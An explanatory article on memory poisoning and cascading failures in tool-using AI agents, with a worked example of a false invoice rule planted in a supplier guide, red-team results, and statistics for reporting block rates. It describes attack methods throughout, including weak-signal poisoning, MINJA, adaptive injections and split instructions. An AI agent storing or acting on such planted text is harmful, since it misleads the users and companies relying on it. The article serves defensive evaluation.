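# Input filters and architectural controls against memory poisoning and cascading failures in AI agents

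## How memory poisoning and cascading failures work, and where a defence can act

A tool-using agent is a language model that carries out tasks in steps by calling software tools such as search, email or code execution. If asked to settle the month's invoices, for example, it might open the mailbox, read the attachments, look up the suppliers and start the payments, choosing each step after reading the result of the last. During the task, the model works from the text in its context window, which is limited to what it can process at one time. That text disappears when the session ends, so many agents also have a persistent memory, which is text that the agent stores in one session and reads back in later ones. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts the contents of such memories into facts about the user or the surroundings, records of past tasks and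 their outcomes, and procedures, which are steps that the agent can load and follow when a similar task comes up.

Memory poisoning means getting harmful content into an agent's persistent memory so that it affects later sessions. A cascading failure is an error or compromise that spreads to other agents, tools or sessions. A poisoned memory entry can start a cascade, but so can many other faults. An obvious defence is an input filter, which checks prompts, retrieved documents or tool results before they reach the agent's model. How much a filter can stop depends on how much can be detected from the incoming text alone.

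### One false rule, followed through five stages

A supplier, Harrow Paper, sends a company a guide to its new invoicing system. The guide contains several pages of routine instructions and one false sentence: under company policy, invoices below £5,000 from this supplier need no second signature. The *entry* stage occurs when an employee asks the finance agent to summarise the guide and the agent reads it.

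The agent has standing instructions to save anything useful for later work. A rule about signatures looks useful, so the agent writes it to memory. The guide then drops out of the context, but the entry remains. Unless the system has kept a record of the entry's provenance (where the text came from), the entry looks the same as a rule that the finance director dictated. Dash and colleagues conclude that current systems have no robust way of tracking provenance, and that typically nothing checks an entry after the model decides to save it and before it enters the store.

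Three weeks later a different employee asks the agent to clear the week's invoices, and *retrieval* loads the rule into the agent's context. Agents differ in how they retrieve memories. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. HERMES, an agent from Nous Research, copies its persistent memory into the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) at the start of each session, so a false entry is in the context without any search.

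The agent then calls the payment tool and pays Harrow Paper £4,800 on one signature. This *action* is the first step that loses anybody money. The agent includes the payment and the rule behind it in its weekly report. A second agent, which keeps the supplier records, reads the report and marks Harrow Paper as exempt from the second signature. This is the *spread* of the false rule to a second store, even though the second agent never had the guide in its context. WorkOS, a vendor of identity software, describes the same loop in a memory that several agents share. One agent stores a malicious entry, another retrieves it during a routine task, and that agent's output goes back into the store as a new entry.

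| Stage | In the example | Control that can act there | What the control has to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | The agent reads the supplier's guide | Input filter | The text of the guide |
| Write | The agent saves the false rule | Memory check on writing | The proposed entry and, if the system keeps it, its provenance |
| Retrieval | A later session loads the rule | Memory check on reading | The entry, its provenance and the task in hand |
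| Action | The agent pays on one signature | Permission, monitor | The payment that the agent requests |
| Spread | A second agent copies the rule | Isolation, monitor, rollback | Messages between agents, logs, saved copies of memory |

The input filter acts first and has the least information. The sentence on signatures looks normal, and checking whether it is false requires the company's real policy, which is not in the guide. A memory check can also use the entry's provenance, if the system has kept it. A supplier's document should not set its customer's payment rules, so the system can refuse the entry without determining whether the rule is true.

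A permission is a rule outside the model about what the agent may do, and it works without any information about memory. If the payment tool releases nothing without two signatures, the £4,800 is not paid, but the false entry stays in memory and the agent may still tell an employee that one signature is enough. A monitor, which watches what the agent does and raises an alarm, might detect a run of single-signature payments, though probably not the first one. Rollback restores the memory to an earlier saved state. This removes the false rule along with every good entry added since then, and it does not recover the money. It helps with the second agent only if somebody knows that the rule reached it.

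An attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach a stated harmful outcome, and that outcome can be at any of several stages. Dash and colleagues describe a memory system as a triple (S, W, R): a persistent store S, a write function W that turns the current context into an update of the store, and a retrieval function R that selects a subset of the entries for a given query. They count an attack as successful if the store after the session contains the attacker's target instruction or a paraphrase of it, which in the example happens three weeks before the payment. They count separately how often a stored entry influences a later session. The same attack will have a high success rate at one stage and a lower rate at a later stage.

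### Four ways into memory

Text, such as the harmless fact that the weekly report goes out on Thursdays, can reach the memory store through four write channels. Dash and colleagues distinguish these channels by what triggers the write and what determines the stored content.

The simplest channel is an explicit instruction in the context, such as "remember that the report goes out on Thursdays", which the agent saves as given. The instruction should come from the user, but an email can contain the same words, and a language model processes all its input as one sequence with no structural boundary between instructions and data.

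Under a standing storage policy, an agent can save information without a specific request. For example, the builder has told the agent to save relevant information, and the agent saves a memo that mentions Thursdays in passing because the model classifies it as relevant. These policies are often vague, so what gets saved depends on how the model interprets them.

Compaction condenses a long history into a shorter record when a session ends or the context window fills up. Three of the day's emails mentioned the Thursday report, so the point stays in the summary and the agent stores it. In the fourth channel, the agent turns experience into a procedure. It compiles the report, sends it on Thursday, recognises that the job will come up again and saves the steps as a reusable skill.

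The last two channels are hard to protect with a filter on incoming text, because the model writes the stored text itself. Compaction prompts usually do not require the model to keep trusted and untrusted sources apart, so a claim from a stranger's web page can end up in the same summary as the user's instructions. When agents refine their own saved skills, each run without an error counts as confirmation and later revisions build on the existing steps, so a bad step becomes harder to separate from the good ones. In its guidance, Amazon Web Services (AWS) warns builders against validating content only at a system's public boundary when tool outputs, messages between agents and memory consolidation also write to the store. Filtering tool results and agent messages closes part of that gap, but consolidation still needs its own check.

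### Strong and weak signals

A strong-signal attack contains a detectable pattern, such as a command to remember, while a weak-signal attack reads like ordinary content. In a harmless example, "Remember for future sessions that the weekly report goes out on Thursdays" carries a strong signal and "The weekly report goes out on Thursdays" carries a weak one, although an agent may store the same fact from either. The false rule in the Harrow Paper guide is a weak-signal attack.

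MPBench, a benchmark by Dash and colleagues, contains six classes of attack. They count three as strong: direct commands to store something, conditional commands that depend on the user's next reply, and repetition that makes content seem important during compaction. The three weak classes are false facts, invented records of past successes, and harmful steps inside a procedure. The benchmark's data format also has a middle grade, so the division between strong and weak is less sharp than these groups suggest.

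Dash and colleagues argue from this distinction that defences against poisoning must operate on the write path and not at the input boundary, and the filters they tested detected strong-signal attacks more often than weak ones. Part of this argument is true by definition, because a weak-signal attack is one whose text has no pattern to find. The definition does not establish how many real attacks are of that kind. Moving the check to the write path also does not help by itself, because a memory check that examines only the wording of the false signature rule has no more information than the filter. The check is more useful when it also has the entry's source or a precise statement of what the agent may store. Nearly all of Dash and colleagues' proposals supply one or the other (narrow write policies, provenance, isolation of sources, and monitoring of stored entries against what the agent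 may do), but they did not test these proposals.

### The early demonstrations

MPBench assumes a fairly weak attacker, an outsider who can put text on a web page or in an email but cannot read or change the agent's memory, alter the system prompt, or pose as the user. Two earlier demonstrations assumed a stronger attacker.

In *AgentPoison* (Chen and colleagues, 2024), the attacker places a small number of harmful entries directly in an agent's memory or knowledge base, and the agent retrieves them when a later request contains a chosen trigger. *AgentPoison* reports an average attack success rate of at least 80% with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned. Dash and colleagues object that the need for direct access to memory limits how far this threat model applies to real deployments. The assumption of direct access is more plausible when the agent runs over a document collection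 that many people can edit.

In 2025, Dong and colleagues removed the need for direct access to the agent's memory with MINJA (memory injection attack). Their attacker only sends queries, as any user could, and relies on the agent to store the harmful record itself. WorkOS gives the injection success rate as over 95%. This rate is not comparable with AgentPoison's, because it counts harmful records that reached the memory, whereas AgentPoison assumed they were already stored, so its rate can only measure what happened afterwards. MINJA also needs a memory that carries one user's records into another user's sessions, which MPBench leaves out of scope. Outsiders can now attack without direct access or shared memory. *When AI Remembers Too Much*, from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, demonstrates such an attack through outside content on an Amazon Bedrock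 agent.

### OWASP's two entries

OWASP, an open-source security community best known for its ranked lists of software risks, released a Top 10 for agents in December 2025. OWASP (2025) credits the list to more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. It includes Memory and Context Poisoning (ASI06) and Cascading Failures (ASI08), where ASI stands for OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative.

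*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), the article that launched the list, describes ASI06 as poisoning that reshapes behaviour "long after the initial interaction" and ASI08 as false signals that cascade through automated pipelines "with escalating impact". According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, ASI06 covers an agent's own notes as well as poisoned RAG and embeddings, which are the document collections a system searches before it answers and the numerical representations it uses to search them. SC Media reports that OWASP describes ASI08 as the amplification of an initial defect into system-wide impact. The visible symptoms are rapid propagation, spread from one customer's data to another's, and feedback loops that repeat unsafe actions.

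For ASI06, Vectorize's *OWASP ASI06* describes OWASP's mitigations as defence in depth, meaning several controls in layers so that one can catch what another misses. Vectorize places the defence on both the read and the write path of memory, and lists an audit, a purge and a return to an earlier snapshot as the means of recovery. For ASI08, PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists what containment takes:

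- a design that trusts no component by default, with isolation boundaries between components;
- credentials that the system issues only when a task needs them;
- circuit breakers, which are automatic stops, between the part of the system that plans and the part that executes;
- logs that show any tampering, so that investigators can trace the fault.

Both companies sell products in this area and neither page amounts to a test, but the cascade list notably contains no filter on incoming text. Every item on it limits what a fault can reach or helps people trace the fault afterwards.

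AWS points out that if every agent reads from the same memory pool, one bad write becomes input to all of them. It recommends partitioning memory by session, user, customer, agent or group, and requiring an explicit grant for any access across partitions. In the example, a partition between the finance agent's memory and the supplier records would keep the second agent from loading the false rule directly, but the rule could still reach it through the weekly report, which it is supposed to read.

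### Injection that ends with the session, and cascades that nobody intended

Prompt injection is text in an input that a model follows as though it were a legitimate instruction. It usually lasts only as long as the text is in the context. Dash and colleagues distinguish it from memory poisoning, which needs one successful write rather than harmful text that is present every time. Ending the session removes an ordinary injection, but a poisoned entry stays in memory until somebody finds and deletes it, and by then the original document may no longer be available.

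Prompt injection and memory poisoning overlap in practice. Vectorize notes that poisoning attacks often begin with a prompt injection that gets something stored, so a filter that stops the injection also stops the poisoning. *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, an entry in the research organisation MITRE's catalogue of attack techniques, covers both cases but separates text in memory from text in a single conversation thread. Text can also persist outside memory files. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, the co-lead of the ASI06 entry argues that configuration files and hooks (scripts that run automatically at set points in an agent's work) deserve the same scrutiny as memory files, since they also shape what the agent does later.

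A cascade can start without an attacker. The finance agent could have misread a legitimate guide or invented the signature rule, and the payment and the second agent's record would have followed in the same way. Snyk's *Cascading Failures* defines ASI08 by how a fault spreads, not by its origin. SecureFlag's *Cascading Failures Vulnerability in LLM* lists hallucinations (false statements that a model generates by itself) alongside malicious inputs, corrupted tools and poisoned memory as possible starting points.

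The origin of an error matters to the choice of defence. An input filter that looks for hostile text cannot catch an error that arises inside the model, whereas the two-signature rule on the payment tool works against both mistakes and deliberate deception. Attackers, unlike accidents, can look for the weakest route and try again after a failure. A company whose agents have run for a year without an accidental cascade has therefore learned something about its error rate, but little about what would happen if somebody tried to cause one.

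## A test that reported a 33% block rate, and how to report such figures

A company can test a defence by building weak agents, attacking them, and repeating the attacks with the defence switched on. *Red-Teaming Agentic AI*, by Shirodkar, Nain and colleagues, reports a test of this kind on a product from Prediction Guard, which sells software that enforces policies on AI agents. Six students at the Data Mine, a Purdue University programme that pairs student teams with companies, did the testing from autumn 2025 to spring 2026. Prediction Guard published the report itself, and the lead author is an engineer there who mentored the students, though he included the results that were worst for the product.

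### Ten deliberately weak agents

The students built ten agents, one for each risk on OWASP's list for agents. Each agent had faults that companies leave in when short of time, such as tools with more permissions than the job needs, weak input checks, memory shared across sessions, and trust in other agents' messages. If the students had hardened the agents first, they would have measured the agents' design rather than the product. A test runner ran a suite of attacks on every agent with the product's safeguards off and again with them on. The safeguards differed by risk.

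| Risk | Safeguards switched on | Attacks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Prompt-injection filter, replacement of personal data | 100% |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Prompt-injection filter, replacement of personal data | 100% |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Prompt-injection filter | 75% |
| ASI04 Supply chain | Prompt-injection filter | 75% |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Validation of inputs and outputs | 80% |
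| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Prompt-injection filter | 33% (1 of 3) |
| ASI07 Communication between agents | Prompt-injection filter | 100% |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Circuit breaker, injection detection | 33% (1 of 3) |
| ASI09 Exploitation of human trust | Prompt-injection filter, factuality and toxicity checks | 100% |
| ASI10 Rogue agents | Confirmation step before high-risk actions | 100% |

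For memory poisoning, Shirodkar and colleagues say the block rate was low because in many cases the agent had saved the instruction before the product analysed it. Harmless prompts in later interactions then kept producing manipulated output. They describe cascading failures as a similar problem and conclude that inspecting individual requests cannot solve either.

The cascading-failure result is weaker support for that conclusion than it looks, because the agent in that test already had a circuit breaker, so two of the three attacks got past an architectural control as well as a filter. In the rogue-agent test, by contrast, a confirmation step blocked every attack. The agent, the attacks and the safeguards all changed from row to row, so the table doesn't show whether a low block rate came from a weak safeguard or from harder attacks.

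Prediction Guard has since added provenance records for memory writes, narrower permissions, and tighter control over which tools an agent can reach. Shirodkar and colleagues give no results from a retest with these additions, so the test doesn't show how much the additions help.

### What one case in three can show

If a single attack had gone the other way, either 33% would have been 0% or 67%. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true block rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For small counts a common choice is the Wilson interval. If a defence blocks x of n attacks, p = x/n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the ends of the interval are

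(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 1/3 and n = 3, this comes to 0.427 ± 0.365, or about 6% to 79%. A filter that blocks 80% of attacks on average would stop at most one of three in about one test in ten, and a filter that blocks 5% would stop at least one in about one test in seven. The result does make a nearly perfect filter unlikely, because a filter with a true block rate of 95% would let two or more of three attacks through less than 1% of the time.

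Estimating a block rate near one third to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes z²p(1 − p)/0.1² = 3.84 × 0.222/0.01 ≈ 85.4 cases, so a test needs 86 memory-poisoning attacks. These must be distinct, since 86 rewordings of one idea carry much less information. The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. Attacks written by six students are not a random sample of the attacks that criminals will write, however many the students write.

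Results of 0% and 100% need intervals too. If one of the 100% rows in the table was based on four attacks, its interval would run from 51% to 100% and overlap with the interval for memory poisoning. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026), a study of attacks through persistent memory, gives an interval for every 0% result. The interval for the true success rate extends up to 28% when no attack succeeds in 10 runs, and up to 9% when none succeeds in 40.

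### The pooled figure

Shirodkar and colleagues also report that, across the whole suite, the product cut the attack success rate from 81% to 23% and blocked 77% of the attacks that had succeeded against the unprotected agents. These figures cannot both be right, because a fall from 81% to 23% is a reduction of (81 − 23)/81, or 72%.

77 and 23 add to 100, so 23% is probably the share of previously successful attacks that still got through. In that case, the attack success rate with the product on was 0.23 × 0.81, or about 19% of all attempts, and the product did slightly better than its maker claimed.

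The percentages also allow a guess at the counts. The smallest whole numbers that fit the table are one of four attacks let through for each of ASI03 and ASI04, one of five for ASI05, and two of three for each of ASI06 and ASI08, for a total of seven. Seven is 23% of 30, and 30 is 81% of 37. A suite of 37 attacks, of which 30 worked without the product and seven with it, would therefore fit everything except the claim that the success rate fell to 23%. Larger numbers in some categories would also fit.

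On these counts, memory poisoning and cascading failures accounted for six of the 30 attacks and four of the seven that got through. The product blocked 2 of 6 attacks (33%) in those two categories and 21 of 24 (88%) in the other eight. The overall rate of 77% is close to 88% only because the suite had few memory and cascade attacks. A company that faced equal numbers of attacks from the two groups could expect the same product to block about 60%. If the true block rate were the same in every category, a gap this large would appear less than 2% of the time, but such gaps are more common when the two worst of ten categories are picked out afterwards. A better reason to believe the weakness is real is that a filter cannot stop an instruction the agent saves before the filter has examined it.

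US government guidance warns against relying on such averages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the national standards institute NIST, tests agents for hijacking, its term for prompt injection through data the agent reads. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports an average attack success rate of 57% over five harmful tasks. The mildest was sending an innocuous email to a stranger, and the worst was emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and sending a ransom demand. Success rates differed widely between tasks, and one of the more successful attacks, downloading and running a malicious script, was also among the most damaging. CAISI recommends looking at the results for each task as well as the average.

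### Denominator, baseline and stage

The meaning of "blocked 77%" depends on whether it is a share of all attempts or only of those that would succeed without the defence. The choice of denominator can greatly change a figure. For example, suppose an input filter rejects 90 of 100 attacks and 5 of the remaining 10 succeed. The attack success rate is 5% of all attempts, or 50% of the attempts that reached the agent. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) defines attack success over executed queries only, which corresponds to the 50% in this example. This definition is legitimate, but a reader who compares the result with a rate over all attempts will think the defence much worse than it is.

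Sunil and colleagues studied an agent that answers questions about patients' health records and keeps one memory for all hospital staff. Attackers try to make the agent treat one patient's identifier as another's, so that a doctor gets the wrong patient's data. The defence has two layers. A guard agent screens queries and outputs, then a memory check gives each proposed entry a trust score between 0 and 1 and stores only high-scoring entries.

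Using GPT-4o-mini as the model, Sunil and colleagues sent 101 poisoned queries. The memory check blocked only two, a block rate of 1.98%, but no poisoned query entered memory. They think the guard agent stopped many of the others earlier, in which case the rate is low because the memory check had little left to block. Keeping poison out of memory was no great success for the memory check either, because it rejected all 23 candidate entries it received, including harmless ones. The agent ended the test with nothing in its long-term memory.

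Sunil and colleagues repeated the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash as both agent and guard. The memory check accepted 82 of 151 candidate entries and gave each accepted entry a perfect trust score, but 54 of the 82 were poisoned. It rejected the other 69, which they report as blocking 45.7% of the workload. That percentage is calculated from all candidate entries, including harmless ones, so it does not measure the share of attacks that the check stopped.

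A result measured with a defence also needs a baseline measured without it under the same conditions. Sunil and colleagues first ran the attack, a version of MINJA, with no defence. Against GPT-4o-mini it succeeded 62% of the time when the memory started empty and 6.67% of the time when the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the patient under attack. When the agent retrieved ten memories for each question instead of three, success against the filled memory rose to 38%. A tester who measured the baseline with an empty memory and then tested a useless defence with a filled one would report that the defence cut the attack's success rate by about 90%.

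Baselines also differ between models. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports browser-agent tests in which improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate from 13.8% to 1.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.0% to 1.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguards removed 86% of the successful attacks on Sonnet and 83% of those on Opus, so the final rate is lower for Opus because its baseline was lower. Reporting only the final rates would make the safeguards look more effective on Opus.

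Success rates can differ completely between stages of an attack. In the same health-record study, Llama 3.1 8B with six legitimate entries in memory accepted 99.95% of poisoned instructions but then gave the attacker's wrong answer in none of the tests. Both figures are useful because an entry that has no effect today may still do harm when the agent retrieves more memories or the company changes the model.

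### Giving credit to the right defence

Products usually combine several defences, and a single before-and-after comparison cannot show which of them stopped the attacks. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) switched defences on separately and sent 17 attack probes to four small test servers that imitate a language-model application. The probes covered five of the risks on OWASP's other list, which is for language-model applications in general. Maiorano counted each harmful response as a finding.

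The server with no defence produced 40 findings. A filter that refuses requests containing known attack phrases reduced this to 25, removing all findings of jailbreaks (prompts meant to make a model ignore its rules) and system prompt leaks. Budget controls, which limit the length of answers, the choice of model and the rate of requests, reduced the count to 6. Those six concerned tools that the server would list for anyone who asked. They disappeared only on the server that had both defences, required authentication to list tools, and removed credentials from the text.

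Some of the credit in these counts was still misplaced. The budget controls removed every finding of leaked sensitive information, though they were not designed to, because the rate limit cut off the sequence of requests before the leak occurred. A company that later raised the limit would get the leak back. In another test, with 60 attack templates, the servers with a rate limit at first appeared to block 98 to 100% of attacks. When Maiorano sent the requests more slowly, the block rate fell to 0% with budget controls alone and 10% with the full set. The servers give fixed responses, so the percentages do not carry over to real agents, but a tester could make the same mistake with any system that limits requests.

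In the Purdue test, the circuit breaker and the injection detector were on together, so either could have blocked the one cascade attack that was stopped. Running the same attacks four times (with neither control, with each one alone, and with both) would have separated their effects.

Leong proposes two conditions for claims about memory attacks and defences. One of them, the Retrieval-Fidelity Criterion, requires that the agent can actually retrieve the malicious document through the same channel it uses during the attack. Leong's own first test failed this condition because the document collection was empty, and 21 models produced no successful attack in 210 runs. Once the document was in the collection, three Gemini models that had appeared resistant sent data to the attacker in 1, 5 and 10 of 10 runs. A fault in the test software can have the same effect as a missing document. GPT-5.1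 carried out the attack in 0 of 10 runs when a bug saved only the name of a memory and not its content, and in all 10 runs after the bug was fixed.

The Defence Attribution Validity Criterion requires that the attack succeed again when the tester repeats the undefended run in a fresh environment, and that the defended and undefended runs look alike until the defence first acts. For one open-weight model, attack success seemed to fall from 100% to 0% with a defence that acts only when the agent reads its memory. But the defended and undefended runs had already diverged in the first session, before the agent read any memory, so Leong did not credit the defence.

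The Purdue test does reasonably well on reachability, because 81% of the attacks succeeded without safeguards, so most of them must have reached their target. It is unknown whether that baseline would reproduce, because Shirodkar and colleagues report only one figure and no repeat of the test.

### More than one attempt

A block rate usually describes a single attempt, but an attacker who loses nothing by failing can try again. If a defence blocks 90% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

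Real attempts are not independent, and published results by number of attempts show how far off the formula is. CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card (a developer's account of its tests on a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested working through a graphical interface without safeguards. In the July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic compares its own and other developers' models on 1,130 attacks from a later Gray Swan benchmark. The last column below is calculated from the single-attempt rate with the formula for independent attempts.

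| Model and source | Success, one attempt | Success, repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (CAISI) | 57% | 80% after 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (The Decoder) | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (VentureBeat) | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (Anthropic) | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
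| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | 3% |

The attacker's success rate rises with every additional attempt, but more slowly than the formula predicts. This is probably because almost any attack works in some scenarios and nearly all attacks fail in others, so many repeated successes come in scenarios where an earlier attempt had already worked. Filters can be an extreme case, because many give the same verdict on the same text every time. If a filter has a 90% block rate because it catches nine kinds of attack and misses one, resending a caught attack never works, while an attack of the missed kind works on the first try. The 65% is therefore a rough estimate of the success rate over ten tries, and a measured rate is better.

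The choice of denominator also matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. In the coding tests for Claude Opus 5, the attacker made 200 attempts on each of 40 scenarios. With extended thinking on and no safeguards, 0.56% of the attempts succeeded, but 13 scenarios had at least one success. The per-scenario figure is more relevant to the owner of an agent that reads a public inbox all year, unless the owner would notice and stop someone who tried 200 times.

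### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks, whereas an adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. CAISI compared the two on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in simulated office, travel, chat and banking tasks. The strongest attack from the existing list succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks against this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on others, where the strongest succeeded 81% of the time. Reporting only the static result would have badly understated the model's vulnerability.

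Much less effort can weaken a simple filter. Maiorano had a language model reword each of the 60 attack templates five times. The phrase filter had blocked 6 of the 60 originals, and it blocked 5 of the 300 rewordings. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a much larger effort, an open contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts on 13 models and found at least one successful attack on every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, so neither "every model was broken" nor a single average is an adequate summary.

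Adaptive tests can also be too harsh. Anthropic points out that the attackers in its tests practise on the test scenarios and get many tries, while most real attackers do not know the system they face and risk detection each time. Figures from different kinds of test are therefore hard to compare. OpenAI gives GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, which would correspond to 3.7% of attacks succeeding, while Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 31.5% for one of its models without safeguards. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's score covers known attacks on a single type of system, whereas Anthropic's rate is for an attacker that adapted in real time across 129 browser environments.

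### False positives

The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that a defence blocks or flags. Shirodkar and colleagues do not report this rate and could not have measured it with their test suite, which contains only attacks. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 100% in all ten categories. Similarly, the memory check on GPT-4o-mini kept its memory clean by rejecting all 23 entries.

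Because attacks are rare, even a modest false positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. Suppose that a company's agents write 10,000 entries to memory in a month and 10 of them are poisoned. A memory check that detects 90% of poisoned entries finds nine. If it also flags 5% of the 9,990 harmless entries, it raises about 500 false alarms, and under 2% of all its alarms are real. At a minute per alarm, an employee would spend more than eight hours to find nine bad entries, and would have good reason to start approving flagged entries without reading them. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

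The number of poisoned entries in the example is made up, and a company under attack will have more. The calculation needs that number, which can't be worked out from a detection rate. A report should therefore state how many harmless items the tester ran through the defence and how many of them the defence flagged, so that readers can use their own estimate of how common attacks are.

### Versions, dates and the 33% result restated

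Results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. In Leong's tests, GPT-5 sent data to the attacker in 1 of 10 runs, and its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all 10. By contrast, Anthropic reports that in the coding tests 7.03% of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, both with extended thinking and without safeguards. Anthropic trained the attacker on earlier models, which probably makes the newer one look more resistant than it is. Attacks change as well, and Shirodkar and colleagues warn that a fixed test suite goes out of date quickly. A block rate reported without a date, model or product version is difficult to check and soon becomes unusable.

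With what is known about the Purdue test, its two weakest results could read as follows:

In the 2025–26 academic year, students working with the vendor Prediction Guard attacked deliberately weak agents, one for each OWASP risk. The vendor's prompt-injection filter stopped 1 of 3 memory-poisoning attacks (33%; 95% Wilson interval 6% to 79%). On a different agent, injection detection and a circuit breaker together stopped 1 of 3 cascading-failure attacks (same interval). The three attacks in each test appear to be those that succeeded with the safeguards off. The vendor's account omits the stage at which an attack counted as successful, the false positive rate, the number of attempts per attack, the model and product versions, and whether the attackers adapted to the safeguards. It also reports no retest with the provenance records and narrower permissions that the vendor added afterwards.

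## Limits on filters that follow from logic and probability

A filter that stops one in three memory-poisoning attacks may be a poor filter, or it may be close to the best any filter could do in that position. Repeating the test would not show which. Some limits follow from a filter's place in the system and the information it receives, no matter who builds it. Each of these limits rests on assumptions, though, and a builder can try to design a system where they don't hold.

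### Text that never reaches the filter

A filter cannot stop text that does not pass through it, and builders often filter one route but leave another open. *The Two Boundaries* (McCann, 2026) describes an agent that can send email, query a database and browse the web, with a filter that checks outgoing email for sensitive data. If the agent sends the data out through the browser instead, the email filter does not check it. Inputs have the same gap when a company filters its users' prompts but not tool results.

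Small gaps add up over many actions, as they do over repeated attacks. If a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act, McCann calculates that the chance of at least one uncovered action is 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000. This again assumes independence, but an agent whose work never uses an uncovered route stays covered however long it runs.

Filtering every channel requires a complete list of channels. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) audited 14 public set-ups for testing agents and found unintended channels. In one set-up, each agent runs in its own container (a walled-off software environment), but the containers share a network by default. They started a small service in one container and read three newly created markers from it in another. They supplied the service's address themselves, so the test shows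 that the path exists but not that an agent would find it. Switching off the receiving container's network closed the path.

Even a complete set of filters can miss an attack if each filter checks inputs one at a time. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Devil is in the Context* that an attacker can split an instruction between two documents that are each harmless when read alone.

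The remaining content is what the agent composes itself. Suppose Harrow Paper's guide had only called invoices below £5,000 "low-risk", and the company's real policy waived the second signature for low-risk invoices. The agent could then combine the two in a summary that states the harmful rule, although no incoming text contained it. A memory check can inspect the summary before the agent stores it, but *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how summarising can remove a claim's source while the claim keeps its apparent authority, so later filtering by source fails.

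### Harmful text that looks harmless

How far wording can take a detector depends on how much harmful and harmless texts differ. The total variation distance measures this. If P is the distribution of harmful texts and Q that of harmless ones, the distance is the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of texts A:

TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where the sum runs over all possible texts x. It is 0 when the two distributions are the same and 1 when they have no text in common. A detector in effect picks a set of texts to flag. Its detection rate is the probability of that set under P and its false positive rate is the probability under Q, so the detection rate can exceed the false positive rate by at most the distance. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, uses this standard inequality to study software that tries to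 recognise AI-written essays, but it holds for any detector.

In a hypothetical example, a finance agent receives three kinds of text in made-up proportions, and nothing in the wording distinguishes harmful texts from harmless ones of the same kind.

| Kind of text | Share of harmful texts | Share of harmless texts |
|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 35% | 5% |
| Statement about payment rules | 40% | 40% |
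| Anything else | 25% | 55% |

The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, and half their sum gives a distance of 0.3. A detector with a 5% false positive rate can therefore catch at most 35% of the harmful texts. Flagging every command to remember reaches this limit. Also flagging the statements about payment rules raises detection to 75%, but it raises the false positive rate to 45%.

Accepting more false positives is seldom an option when attacks are rare. For one detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, 89% of alarms would be real if one text in ten were an attack, but only 7% would be real if one in a thousand were.

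Garland adds that when a vendor sells one filter to many customers, the average false-positive rate may look tolerable even though the filter is useless to some of them. Suppose that for a tenth of the customers, ordinary text lies within 0.05 of attack text. A filter that detects 80% of attacks must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those customers' harmless texts, which alone contributes at least 7.5 percentage points to the average over all customers.

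Nobody knows the true distance for memory poisoning, and it can change because attackers choose their wording. If a detector catches 90% of the attacks in its test with 5% false positives, the distance for those attacks is at least 0.85. Poor detector performance doesn't show that the distance is small, since a better detector might exist.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested his own company's memory system, whose screening catches 83% of the indirect prompt injections in one collection. He gave it 360 false statements phrased as ordinary conversation, such as a wrong count of the user's playlists, and the system accepted all of them. He argues that no screen that reads only the content would do much better, because the wording doesn't show whether a statement is false. This is convincing for a single statement, but his attack stored each false value three times in different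 phrasings, and a check that compared entries might notice the repetition.

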